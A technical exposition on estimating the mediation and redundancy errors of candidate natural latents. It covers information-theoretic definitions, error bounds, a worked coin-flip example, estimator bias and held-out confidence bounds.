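# Estimating the mediation and redundancy errors of candidate latent variables from sampled data

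## What a natural latent is and which errors must be measured

A latent variable is a quantity that is not observed directly but that a statistical model uses to explain observed data. For example, a model might use a gas's temperature to explain the motions of its molecules, or a die's bias to explain a long record of rolls. A natural latent also meets two conditions relative to a chosen set of observables X1, ..., Xn, which are measured variables or groups of variables. The observables are independent of one another given the latent (mediation), and each observable alone is enough to recover the latent's value (redundancy).

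Wentworth and Lorell (2025) reached these conditions in *Natural Latents* by studying a problem about translation. Two people, or a person and a machine, can agree on every prediction about the observables and still explain them with quite different hidden variables. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob's latent makes the observables independent. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure her own latent is a function of his exactly when hers is a natural latent.

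Real variables almost never meet the conditions exactly. For example, two chunks of the same gas give slightly different temperature readings, and the chunks may remain slightly dependent after the temperature is fixed. We therefore need to know how far a candidate latent Λ is from meeting each condition. This error is naturally measured in units of information.

### The information quantities

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how uncertain its value is. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) relates entropy to compression. If each outcome is given a codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another, the shortest possible average codeword length is close to the entropy. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469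 bits, or 0.325 nats.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. If Y copies a fair coin X but gets it wrong one time in ten, H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from seeing X. For the noisy copy, it is 0.531 bits (0.368 nats). It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

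Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the information X and Y still share once Z is known. If X and Y are both exact copies of a fair coin flip Z, they share 1 bit, but nothing given Z. Conditioning can also create dependence. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, they share 0 bits on their own but 1 bit (0.693 nats) given Z, because anyone who knows Z can work out one flip from the other.

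The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], is the average extra code length when outcomes follow P but the code was designed for Q. Coding flips of a fair coin as if it landed heads 90% of the time adds an average of 0.737 bits (0.511 nats) per flip. Total correlation, TC(X) = H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X1, ..., Xn), generalizes mutual information, which is the two-variable case. It equals the KL divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the marginal distributions. Three copies of one fair coin flip have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits (1.386 nats).

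The exact value of a continuous quantity has infinite entropy in this sense. "Temperature" below therefore means temperature rounded to some fixed step.

### Mediation and redundancy in a gas

Λ mediates when P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) equals the product of the P(Xi | Λ). It is redundant when there are functions f1, ..., fn such that Λ = fi(Xi) for every i.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium in a fixed container, where the observer does not know the temperature beforehand. X1 and X2 are the full molecular states of two chunks of the gas that are far apart. Before the temperature is known, the chunks are correlated, because fast molecules in one are evidence that the gas is hot and so that molecules in the other are fast too. Once the temperature is known, the state of one chunk provides no further information about the other, because chaotic motion has scrambled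 everything else, so the temperature satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because either chunk, if reasonably large, contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature very precisely.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. The complete state of the first chunk mediates perfectly, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. But it fails badly at redundancy, because one cannot infer the state of the first chunk's molecules from the second chunk. A constant is perfectly redundant but explains none of the correlation. An earlier forum post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, gives milder examples of both failures. A mediator may carry surplus information, such as the pressure and temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll. A redundant variable may carry too little, such as a single bit for whether the gas is above 50°C. Only a variable that does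 well on both conditions is interesting, so judging a candidate requires measuring both errors.

Requiring errors of exactly zero is also too strict, because even slight noise can rule out every useful exact natural latent. With two observables, an exact natural latent requires that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and that X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value. If noise gives every combination of values some positive probability, however small, then f1 and f2 must agree on every combination, so both must be constant. A constant mediates only if the observables are already independent.

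### From diagrams to errors

Wentworth and Lorell write each condition as a Bayesian network, a diagram that represents one way to factor a joint distribution. A diagram's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the factored one. Each of these divergences simplifies to one of the quantities above.

For mediation the factored distribution is P(Λ) times the product of the P(Xi|Λ). The true distribution is P(Λ) P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ). The factor P(Λ) cancels in the ratio and leaves

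E log [ P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) / ∏ P(Xi | Λ) ] = Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = TC(X|Λ).

With two observables the mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ).

The redundancy diagram, Λ ← Xi → Λ, has the same variable at both ends. It means that Xi screens Λ off from itself, which can hold only if Xi determines Λ. The true distribution assigns probability P(xi, λ) to the case where Xi equals xi and both copies of Λ equal λ, while the factored distribution assigns it P(xi) P(λ|xi)². The ratio of the first to the second is 1/P(λ|xi), and its expected logarithm under the true distribution is H(Λ|Xi), the deterministic redundancy error.

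*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) describes this error as the average number of bits needed to specify Λ for someone who already has Xi. The post also warns that a small error may not imply other senses of "approximately determined", such as a function of Xi that equals Λ with high probability. For discrete variables, a small error does imply that such a function exists. The most probable value of Λ given Xi is correct with probability at least 2^(−H(Λ|Xi)) on average, when the entropy is in bits, so an error of 0.1 bits guarantees a guess that is correct at least 93% of the time. But a guess can be correct with high probability even when the error is large. For example, if Λ takes a default value 99% of the time and otherwise one of 2^1000 equally likely values, all independently of Xi, then guessing the default is correct 99% of the time, yet H(Λ|Xi) is about 10 bits.

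*Natural Latents: The Math* used a looser condition, now known as stochastic redundancy. It does not ask that X1 settle Λ, only that X1 tell as much about Λ as X1 and X2 together. The factored distribution is P(X1,X2) P(Λ|X1), and the divergence from the truth is

E log [ P(Λ|X1,X2) / P(Λ|X1) ] = I(Λ;X2|X1),

with a matching term I(Λ;X1|X2) for the other observable. The two kinds of error differ by a single entropy:

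H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when all the observables are known. A latent with small deterministic errors therefore also has small stochastic errors, but a latent with small stochastic errors can have large deterministic ones. For example, appending a fair die roll to the temperature leaves the stochastic errors unchanged, because neither chunk carries information about the die, but raises both deterministic errors by 2.58 bits. (Whether a good stochastic latent implies that some other, deterministic one exists is a separate question that belongs with the search over small distributions.) Anyone reporting a "redundancy error" has to specify whether it is the stochastic or the deterministic one.

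For three or more observables, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) also distinguishes strong redundancy, where any one observable carries approximately all the information about Λ, from weak redundancy, where any all-but-one of them together do. A thermometer in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the water's temperature, so temperature is strongly redundant. One roll of a biased die gives little information about its bias, but 999 rolls give about as good an estimate as 1000, so the bias is weakly redundant. The strong stochastic error is I(Λ; all the others | Xi) and the weak one is I(Λ; Xi | all the others). The deterministic versions are H(Λ|Xi) and H(Λ | all the others). With two observables, leaving one out leaves only one, so strong and weak redundancy are the same.

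The strong and weak redundancy errors can differ widely. For a known latent of a multivariate normal distribution, the resampling post reports a mediation error of zero up to rounding, a strong redundancy error of 2.139 bits for one randomly chosen observable, and a weak redundancy error of 0.030 bits, about 70 times smaller. The latent is therefore nearly natural under weak redundancy but far from natural under strong redundancy.

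Even a simple summary of the data can fail weak redundancy. *Natural Latents: The Math* considers replacing the bias of the die with the exact average frequencies of the outcomes. Someone who knows those frequencies and all rolls but one can work out the remaining roll by counting. The weak stochastic error is then the whole entropy of a roll given the others, about 2.58 bits for a nearly fair die, and mediation fails for the same reason. Both failures come from the last few digits of the average. The bias, known only as precisely as the rolls permit, lacks those digits and does well on both conditions. The definition of a candidate latent therefore includes its precision, because rounding the same quantity differently produces different variables.

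### What small errors buy

The errors matter because together they limit how far two latents can disagree. Let Λ be a candidate mediator and Λ' a candidate redundant variable over the same two observables. Then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

The proof takes a few lines. Start by splitting the left side according to what X1 contributes:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1),

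since dropping a condition cannot lower an entropy. To bound the remaining mutual information, add X2 alongside Λ', which can only increase it, and apply the chain rule:

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2).

The last term is at most H(Λ'|Λ,X2), which is at most H(Λ'|X2). Put the pieces together and the inequality follows.

In words, any information about Λ' that both observables carry must have passed through the mediator, so the mediator carries it too. Wentworth and Lorell state this as Theorem 1, that a mediator determines a redundant latent. If both redundancy errors are at most ε_red and the mediation error is ε_med, the right side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, the same constant they use in their worked coin example. Keeping the redundancy errors separate, as above, also solves the exercise they attach to that example, because one of the two errors there is zero and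 the bound therefore halves from about 0.12 bits to 0.058.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. If the observables X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, Λ is a constant, and Λ' is the pair (X1, X2), then the mediation error is 0, each redundancy error is 1 bit, and H(Λ'|Λ) is 2 bits, which equals the bound.

A natural latent is, up to the error, a function of every other mediator, so it is the smallest mediator. Every other redundant variable is likewise a function of the natural latent, so it is also the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. For the converse of the translation result, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if X1 and X2 each determine it, because Bob could always use X1 or X2 as his mediator.

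An error in bits means little unless it is compared with the entropy of the latent. For example, let Λ' be the bit for "above 50°C" and let Λ be another proposed summary of the gas. If the mediation error is 0.05 bits and the redundancy errors are 0.10 and 0.15 bits, the inequality limits H(Λ'|Λ) to at most 0.30 bits. If hot and cold are equally likely, Λ' has 1 bit of entropy, so Λ supplies at least 0.70 bits of it, and the best guess from Λ is right at least 81% of the time. But if the gas is above 50°C in only 4% of cases, Λ' has just 0.24 bits of entropy, so a limit of 0.30 bits tells us nothing about how well Λ predicts it.

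Suppose the mediation error is estimated from samples at 0.05 bits, but the data rule out only values above 0.60 bits. The upper bound on H(Λ'|Λ) is then 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 bits, most of the one bit at stake. A guarantee therefore needs upper bounds on all three errors, not just low point estimates. The same inequality can also show that Λ is a poor mediator. If a direct measurement puts H(Λ'|Λ) at 0.80 bits or more and the redundancy errors total at most 0.25 bits, the mediation error must be at least 0.55 bits, whatever other tests suggested.

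For more than two observables, the inequality holds for any pair, and the mediation error of a pair never exceeds TC(X|Λ). Strong redundancy therefore gives a bound that does not grow with the number of observables. With weak redundancy the bound can grow, and Wentworth and Lorell note that their proven bound for 1000 separate die rolls gets worse as the number of rolls increases. They avoid this by treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the second 500 as X2, since either half gives a decent estimate of the bias. The same data can thus yield a tight bound or a useless one, depending on how the analyst groups them into observables.

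A version of the theorem with stochastic errors has the same shape:

I(Λ';X1,X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2) + I(Λ';X2|X1).

The bound also requires Λ and Λ' to be independent given the observables. Without this assumption, it can fail completely. Let X1, X2 and R be independent fair bits, let Λ' be R, and let Λ record whether X1 and R match. All three errors on the right-hand side are zero, yet given Λ, the variable Λ' reveals X1 exactly, which is one full bit of information. *Natural Latents: The Math* avoids this problem by drawing a fresh copy of the latent from P(Λ'|X), which makes the copy independent of Λ given X. The conclusion is still weaker, because it limits only what Λ' can add about the observables, not Λ' itself. In the forum edition of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell attribute the main shortcoming of an earlier draft to its use of stochastic latents.

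### Known distributions, models and datasets

The errors are easiest to compute when the joint distribution of Λ and the observables is available as a table or a formula. Each error is then a sum, or for normal distributions an expression in the covariance matrix, and no sampling is needed. The 2.139 bits above were computed this way. The obstacle is the number of joint outcomes, which is about a million for twenty yes-or-no observables and about a trillion for forty.

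If a model can generate samples, such as a gas simulation that draws a temperature and then the molecules, the analyst can produce as many joint draws of Λ and the observables as available compute allows. The model's design may also determine some errors without any sampling. If it draws Λ first and then each Xi independently given Λ, the mediation error is exactly zero and only the redundancy error must be estimated. The results apply to a real gas only as far as the simulation is accurate.

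Analysts usually have only a fixed dataset, which makes estimation hard because they cannot add rows and often have no column for Λ. *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent by a conditional distribution P(Λ|X) added to a given distribution of observables, so the analyst chooses P(Λ|X), and the data provide evidence only about the distribution of observables. If the candidate is a function of the observables, such as a rounded average, the analyst can compute the missing column and estimate every error from the same rows. If the candidate is only posited in a model, the column has to come from the model's P(Λ|X), and a mistake in the model affects all the error estimates. In both cases, the rows may lack some of the combinations that matter. For example, a rare value of Λ that never appears in the data still adds to the true H(Λ|Xi), but not to an estimate made from observed frequencies.

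## Coin flips and their median: the errors computed exactly and from samples

The coin example in *Natural Latents* is small enough for an exact calculation, which makes it a good check on estimates from samples. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1000 times, computes the median of the flips, and then flips the same coin another 1000 times. Beforehand, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The observables X1 and X2 are the two batches. The candidate latent Λ is the median of the first batch, which is 1 if at least 500 flips are heads and 0 otherwise. (With exactly 500 heads the median is ambiguous, and their script treats it as 1.)

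### The exact errors

Let C1 and C2 be the numbers of heads in the two batches. Averaging over all possible biases gives each count from 0 to 1000 the same probability, 1/1001. With n = 1000, the distribution of the first count given the second is

P(C1 = c1 | C2 = c2) = [n! / (c1! (n−c1)!)] × [(n+1)! / (c2! (n−c2)!)] × [(c1+c2)! (2n−c1−c2)! / (2n+1)!].

If the second batch has 500 heads, this distribution has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22. A coin known to be fair would give a standard deviation of 16. The extra spread comes from the uncertainty that remains about the coin's bias after 1000 flips.

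Since Λ is a function of the first batch, H(Λ|X1) is zero. The other redundancy error, H(Λ|X2), is an average over the 1001 possible counts in the second batch, and almost all of those counts leave no real doubt:

| Heads in second batch | Probability that Λ = 1 | Uncertainty about Λ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51% | 1.00 |
| 520 | 82% | 0.68 |
| 550 | 98.8% | 0.09 |
| 600 | over 99.999% | under 0.0001 |

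The average is about 0.058 bits, and the counts from 450 to 550 contribute about 97% of it. Wentworth and Lorell check this figure with a rough argument. A batch of 1000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty about the median is then about 1 bit, which gives an average of 0.06 bits. Someone who sees only the second batch and guesses that the first had the same majority will be wrong about 1.8% of the time.

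The median is a much worse mediator. The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is fixed. But a median of 1 is compatible with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and with one that lands heads 95% of the time, and each batch is strong evidence about which it is. Because Λ is a function of X1, the mediation error is

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − I(Λ;X2) ≈ 3.88 − 0.94 ≈ 2.9 bits.

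This is why Wentworth and Lorell use the bias as the mediator in their theorem and the median only as the redundant variable.

### Why redundancy looks too good in a small sample

Suppose an analyst has only N rows of data, each recording one pair of batches, and does not know the formula above. The simplest approach is the plug-in estimator, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. To estimate H(Λ|X2), the analyst groups the rows by the head count of the second batch, computes the entropy of Λ within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its size.

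A group with one row always has zero entropy. If only one row has 507 heads in its second batch, Λ takes a single value in that group, so the estimated uncertainty is zero, but the true uncertainty at 507 heads is about 0.95 bits. With N = 1000, each head count has one row on average. About 37% of the possible counts never appear and another 37% appear once. Typically, only about eight counts appear with both medians, and only these contribute to the estimate, which averages 0.019 bits, a third of the true value.

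Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short proof that the plug-in entropy is too low on average. Write p for the true probabilities and p̂ for the observed frequencies. Then

−Σ p̂ log p̂ = −Σ p̂ log p − D(p̂‖p).

The first term on the right averages to the true entropy, because each frequency is correct on average. The second term subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative. The bias is therefore minus the average divergence of the sample distribution from the true one.

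For large N, this divergence is approximately ½ Σ (p̂i − pi)²/pi. Each frequency has variance pi(1 − pi)/N, so for a variable with m possible values the divergence averages about (m − 1)/(2N) nats. The plug-in entropy is therefore too low by about that amount on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) works through the same expansion term by term.

Since H(Λ|X2) = H(Λ,X2) − H(X2), its bias depends on how many more values the pair (Λ, X2) takes than X2 alone. Λ has two values, so this difference is the number of head counts that can occur with both medians. Only the roughly 100 counts near 500 matter. All 1001 can occur with both medians in principle, but no real dataset will contain a second batch with 300 heads and a first batch with 500 or more. The bias is therefore about −100/(2N) nats, or −72/N bits.

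This approximation predicts that the estimate will be too low by about 0.007 bits at N = 10,000 and 0.0007 bits at N = 100,000. Paninski also derived an exact expression for the average plug-in entropy at any sample size. It gives averages of about 0.050 and 0.057 bits for these two sample sizes, close to the prediction. The approximation fails at N = 1000, where it predicts a bias of −0.072 bits. That would make the estimate negative, and a plug-in entropy cannot be negative.

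The Miller–Madow correction adds back the first-order bias. In the form given in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008), it adds (m₊ − 1)/(2N) to each plug-in entropy, where m₊ is the number of distinct values in the sample. For H(Λ|X2), this adds 1/(2N) nats for every head count seen with both medians.

| Rows | Average rows per head count | Plug-in H(Λ\|X2) (bits) | With Miller–Madow (bits) |
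|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Exact value | | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The correction helps least in small samples, where it is most needed, because it is based on the combinations that appear in the sample and most of the relevant ones are missing. Paninski shows that when an entropy is estimated from far fewer samples than there are possible values, the correction recovers only about half a nat, however large the bias. Other corrections do better. In a simulation reported in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the plug-in estimate of mutual information needed about 100 trials per response value, while two alternatives needed about 3. Scoring a predictor on held-out rows avoids the false zeros.

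### Why mediation looks too bad

For mediation, the same bias pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Conditional mutual information is a combination of four entropies:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1,Λ) + H(X2,Λ) − H(X1,X2,Λ) − H(Λ).

Let X1, X2 and Λ have a, b and k values, and suppose that every combination is possible. The plug-in estimate of each entropy is too low by its number of values minus one, divided by 2N. The largest table by far is the one for all three variables, with abk cells, and its entropy has a minus sign. The total bias is

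[−(ak − 1) − (bk − 1) + (abk − 1) + (k − 1)]/(2N) = (a − 1)(b − 1)k/(2N) nats.

When X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, the true value is zero, so this is the average estimate. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* (2011) notes that 2N times the plug-in estimate is the likelihood-ratio statistic G². Under independence, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(b − 1)k degrees of freedom, which is also the distribution's mean. Dividing by 2N gives the same average estimate, (a − 1)(b − 1)k/(2N).

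For two observables with 100 values each, a latent with 10 values, and 100,000 rows, the formula gives 99 × 99 × 10/200,000, or about 0.49 nats (0.71 bits), of dependence that does not exist. The first-order formula is inaccurate here because each cell averages only one row. With equally likely cells, the true average is about 0.56 nats.

Repeating the experiment would not reveal the error, because the estimate varies by only about 0.002 nats between datasets and would be wrong by nearly the same amount each time. Paninski found the same small variance and large bias in all the common entropy estimators he studied, and he warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

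The common rule of thumb that the chi-square approximation needs at least five data points per parameter does not solve this either. The R package documented in *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009) includes a version of the test that sets the mutual information to zero below this threshold. The example above has 98,010 parameters, so it would need about 490,000 rows. At exactly five rows per parameter, the bias is 1/(2 × 5) = 0.1 nats, whatever the size of the table. That may be acceptable for a test that allows for the bias, but it is too much for an analyst who wants to report a mediation error of 0.05 bits. Reducing the bias to 0.01 bits would take about 7 million rows.

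The analyst can subtract the expected bias, which is the Miller–Madow correction applied to mutual information. This works when the table is well filled but can fail badly when it is sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the correction to contingency tables from neural networks. In the best-sampled tables it averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. In the sparse ones it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, which is impossible for mutual information. The paper found that more sophisticated corrections also failed on sparse tables, but their errors were less obvious because they didn't produce impossible values.

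Carol's median shows both biases in one dataset. With the head counts as observables, the plug-in estimate of the mediation error averages about 7.4 bits at N = 1000, 5.7 bits at N = 10,000 and 3.6 bits at N = 100,000, against a true value of 2.9. At N = 100,000, the redundancy estimate is within 2% of the true value, but the mediation estimate is still almost a quarter too high. The mediation estimate converges more slowly because it depends on pairs of head counts, of which tens of thousands are plausible.

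A low plug-in value of H(Λ|Xi) is therefore weak evidence that a latent is redundant, and a high plug-in value of I(X1;X2|Λ) is weak evidence that it fails to mediate. However, Paninski points out that plug-in mutual information can also be too low when many combinations of values are impossible or very rare. The median's stochastic redundancy error, I(Λ;X1|X2), is an example. X1 fixes Λ, which rules out half of all combinations and makes this error equal to H(Λ|X2), both in the sample and under the true distribution. It therefore has the same downward bias as H(Λ|X2), although the formula above might suggest an upward bias for a conditional mutual information.

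### What the head count achieves

The observables are sequences of flips, but all of these estimates use head counts. A batch of 1000 flips has 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible sequences but only 1001 possible head counts. Given the number of heads, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so the order adds no information about the coin or the other batch. The exact redundancy and mediation errors of the median are therefore the same for counts as for sequences.

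The estimates from samples are very different from the exact errors. With raw sequences, almost every row is unique, and the estimates reflect this rather than any property of the coin. The only sequences likely to repeat are all or nearly all heads or tails, and their median is not in doubt, so the plug-in redundancy error is zero for any feasible N. The plug-in mediation error for 1000 rows is almost 9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the roughly 500 rows that share each median.

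An analyst who does not know the coin model cannot be sure that a summary is lossless, but even a lossy summary can be useful for redundancy, because discarding information about X2 can never reduce H(Λ|X2). For example, replacing the second batch with its median, which has only two values, raises the uncertainty about Λ from 0.058 to 0.129 bits, because the two medians disagree about 1.8% of the time. But 1000 rows are then enough to estimate this uncertainty to within about 0.02 bits, with a bias of only about 0.001 bits. This gives a looser but much more reliable upper limit on the redundancy error than the 0.019 bits from head counts.

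The same trick gives no upper limit on the mediation error, because discarding information about the observables can hide dependence between them. If Carol replaces both batches with their medians, the first observable becomes identical to Λ. Given Λ, it then has no uncertainty and can't depend on the second observable, so the mediation error falls from 2.9 bits to exactly zero.

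## Predicting the latent from one observable: an upper bound on redundancy error

Replacing the second batch of flips with its median gave a reliable upper limit on H(Λ|X2) because the median has only two values. Most observables have no such obvious summary. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a picture of a bike, the observables are small patches of pixels and the latent is the bike's colour. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3072 numbers, and probably no two patches in a dataset are identical. The plug-in redundancy error is then zero, whether or not the patches reveal the colour.

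An analyst can train a classifier to predict the colour from a patch, then score it on new patches. The score gives an upper bound on the redundancy error, however many numbers a patch contains.

### Why log loss bounds the entropy

Suppose Λ has k possible values, and a predictor assigns a probability q(λ|x) to each value after seeing Xi = x. Its log loss on a case is −log q(λ|x) for the value that actually occurred. If p is the true distribution, the expected loss is

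E[−log q(Λ|Xi)] = H(Λ|Xi) + E[D(p(·|Xi)‖q(·|Xi))].

The last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so every predictor's expected loss is at least H(Λ|Xi), with equality only if the predictor gives the true probabilities. This bound still holds if the analyst transforms Xi before fitting, because no function of Xi carries more information about Λ than Xi itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this identity to probes, which are used to predict a property such as part of speech from a neural network's internal activations. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best-performing probe because it gives the tightest bound. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes, because a powerful one might learn the task itself rather than reveal what the network has encoded. The argument for the best-performing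 probe suits redundancy, because redundancy requires only that some function from Xi to Λ exists, however complicated.

The analyst must score the predictor on data that was not used to fit it, because a predictor that memorizes its training rows can have zero loss on them. This is the same false zero that the plug-in estimator can give.

### A confidence bound from 10,000 held-out cases

The average held-out loss is only an estimate of the expected loss, so a guarantee needs a margin. Log loss has no upper limit, which makes a margin impossible without some adjustment. If a predictor gives a value a probability of one in a billion and that value occurs, the loss is 20.7 nats, and a few such cases could be missing from the held-out sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, solve this by requiring a minimum probability. With a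 floor of 0.001, the adjusted predictor is

q′(λ|x) = (1 − 0.001k) q(λ|x) + 0.001.

Every loss now lies between 0 and ln 1000, or 6.91 nats. The adjustment can raise the average loss by at most −ln(1 − 0.001k), which is 0.002 nats for a latent with two values and 0.01 nats for one with ten. A latent with hundreds of values needs a lower floor, but the range of losses grows only with the logarithm of the floor's reciprocal, so a floor of one in a million only doubles the range.

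Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can fall below its expectation. In the form given by Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, the shortfall is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, multiplying by the range of the losses gives a margin of

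6.91 × √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.085 nats, or 0.12 bits.

The average held-out loss plus 0.085 nats is therefore an upper bound on H(Λ|Xi) with 95% confidence. The bound on H(Λ′|Λ) requires limits on two redundancy errors at once, and splitting the 5% failure probability between them raises each margin to 0.094 nats. If the analyst uses the held-out cases to choose the best of 100 predictors, the margin for a single error rises from 0.085 to 0.135 nats. Choosing the predictor on separate data avoids this increase.

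Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, where losses are often close to the maximum. If Λ is nearly redundant, most losses are close to zero. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of this by using the sample variance V of the losses. For losses between 0 and F, the margin is

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7F ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the Bernstein margin is about 0.020 nats, less than a quarter of the Hoeffding margin. Its second term contributes 0.006 nats regardless of the variance. With 10,000 cases, the Bernstein margin is smaller than the Hoeffding margin if the standard deviation is below about 2.9 nats. The analyst should choose between the two before looking at the held-out losses.

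For Carol's coin, a logistic regression of the first median on the second head count comes very close to the true probabilities. With the floor, its loss averages about 0.041 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 nats. On 10,000 held-out rows, the Hoeffding bound on H(Λ|X2) is typically about 0.18 bits and the Bernstein bound about 0.077 bits, compared with a true value of 0.058 bits.

### From error rates to entropy

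Published results often give only a predictor's error rate. Fano's inequality converts this into a bound on entropy. Let e be the probability that a guess based on Xi is wrong, and let h(e) be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability e. Then

H(Λ|Xi) ≤ h(e) + e log(k − 1).

We can see why by describing Λ to someone who already has the guess. We first say whether the guess is right, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, k − 1 values remain, and identifying the correct one takes at most log(k − 1) bits.

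An error rate of 5% therefore limits the redundancy error to 0.29 bits for a latent with two values, 0.44 bits for one with ten and 0.78 bits for one with a thousand. The log(k − 1) term also explains how the earlier latent with 2^1000 rare values could be guessed correctly 99% of the time and still have a redundancy error of about 10 bits.

Error rates usually give a looser bound than log loss, because they don't reflect how uncertain each guess was. If we guess that Carol's two batches have the same majority and are wrong in 180 of 10,000 held-out cases, an exact binomial limit puts the error rate below about 2.04% with 95% confidence. Fano's inequality then gives a bound of 0.144 bits. The log-loss bound is about half that, because the logistic regression's predictions are uncertain only when the second batch has close to 500 heads.

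### Why a high loss does not refute redundancy

A high loss does not show that the redundancy error is large. Xi may leave Λ uncertain, or the predictor may be poor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which carries exactly as much information about any label as the plain text does because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. The topic of the message is therefore just as redundant over the plain and encrypted versions as over two plain copies, but any practical predictor would do no better than chance at predicting the topic from the encrypted version.

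More data of the same kind cannot always resolve the ambiguity. Suppose every value of Xi in the dataset is different, and Λ looks like a series of fair coin flips. One explanation is that Λ is independent of Xi, so H(Λ|Xi) is 1 bit. Another is that Λ is read from a fixed table, filled in by flipping a coin for each possible value of Xi, so H(Λ|Xi) is zero. As long as no value of Xi repeats, both explanations give every dataset the same probability. A guaranteed positive lower bound on H(Λ|Xi) therefore requires either repeated values or an assumption about how Λ depends on Xi, such as that similar patches have similar colours. McAllester and Stratos make the related point that a lower bound on entropy in general would amount to a proof that no model could predict much better.

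The study by Pimentel and colleagues shows the problem. They compared probes on BERT, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence, with probes that received only the word. BERT's representation almost certainly determines which word it represents, so it must carry at least as much information about the word's part of speech. Yet the estimate of this information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, we cannot tell from the estimates alone whether context added nothing or the probes failed to extract what it added.

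### Information that a class of predictors can use

If an analyst cares about what a certain kind of predictor can extract, that can be measured directly. Xu and colleagues define the predictive V-entropy H_V(Y|X) as the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in a chosen class V can achieve. The class might contain all linear classifiers, for example. It must include predictors that ignore X, so that extra information never makes the best prediction worse. The predictive V-information is then

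I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to X. If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities become ordinary entropy and mutual information. A smaller class can only raise the conditional entropy, so

H(Λ|Xi) ≤ H_V(Λ|Xi) ≤ the expected loss of any one predictor in V.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. For example, decrypting a message makes its topic accessible to a linear classifier that could learn nothing from the ciphertext. V-information also depends on direction, because predicting Y from X may be much easier than predicting X from Y. The proof that a mediator determines a redundant latent uses the chain rule for entropy. If V-entropies obeyed this rule, V-information would be symmetric, so they cannot simply replace the entropies in that theorem. However, H_V(Λ′|Xi) is still a valid upper bound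 on H(Λ′|Xi).

With V-information, a large enough sample can also show that no predictor in V recovers Λ from Xi, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove is two-sided. Part of the bound depends on the complexity of V. If every predicted probability is at least 0.001, the rest is about 0.38 nats for 10,000 rows at 95% confidence. If V contains only linear classifiers, some other function may still recover Λ when none of them does.

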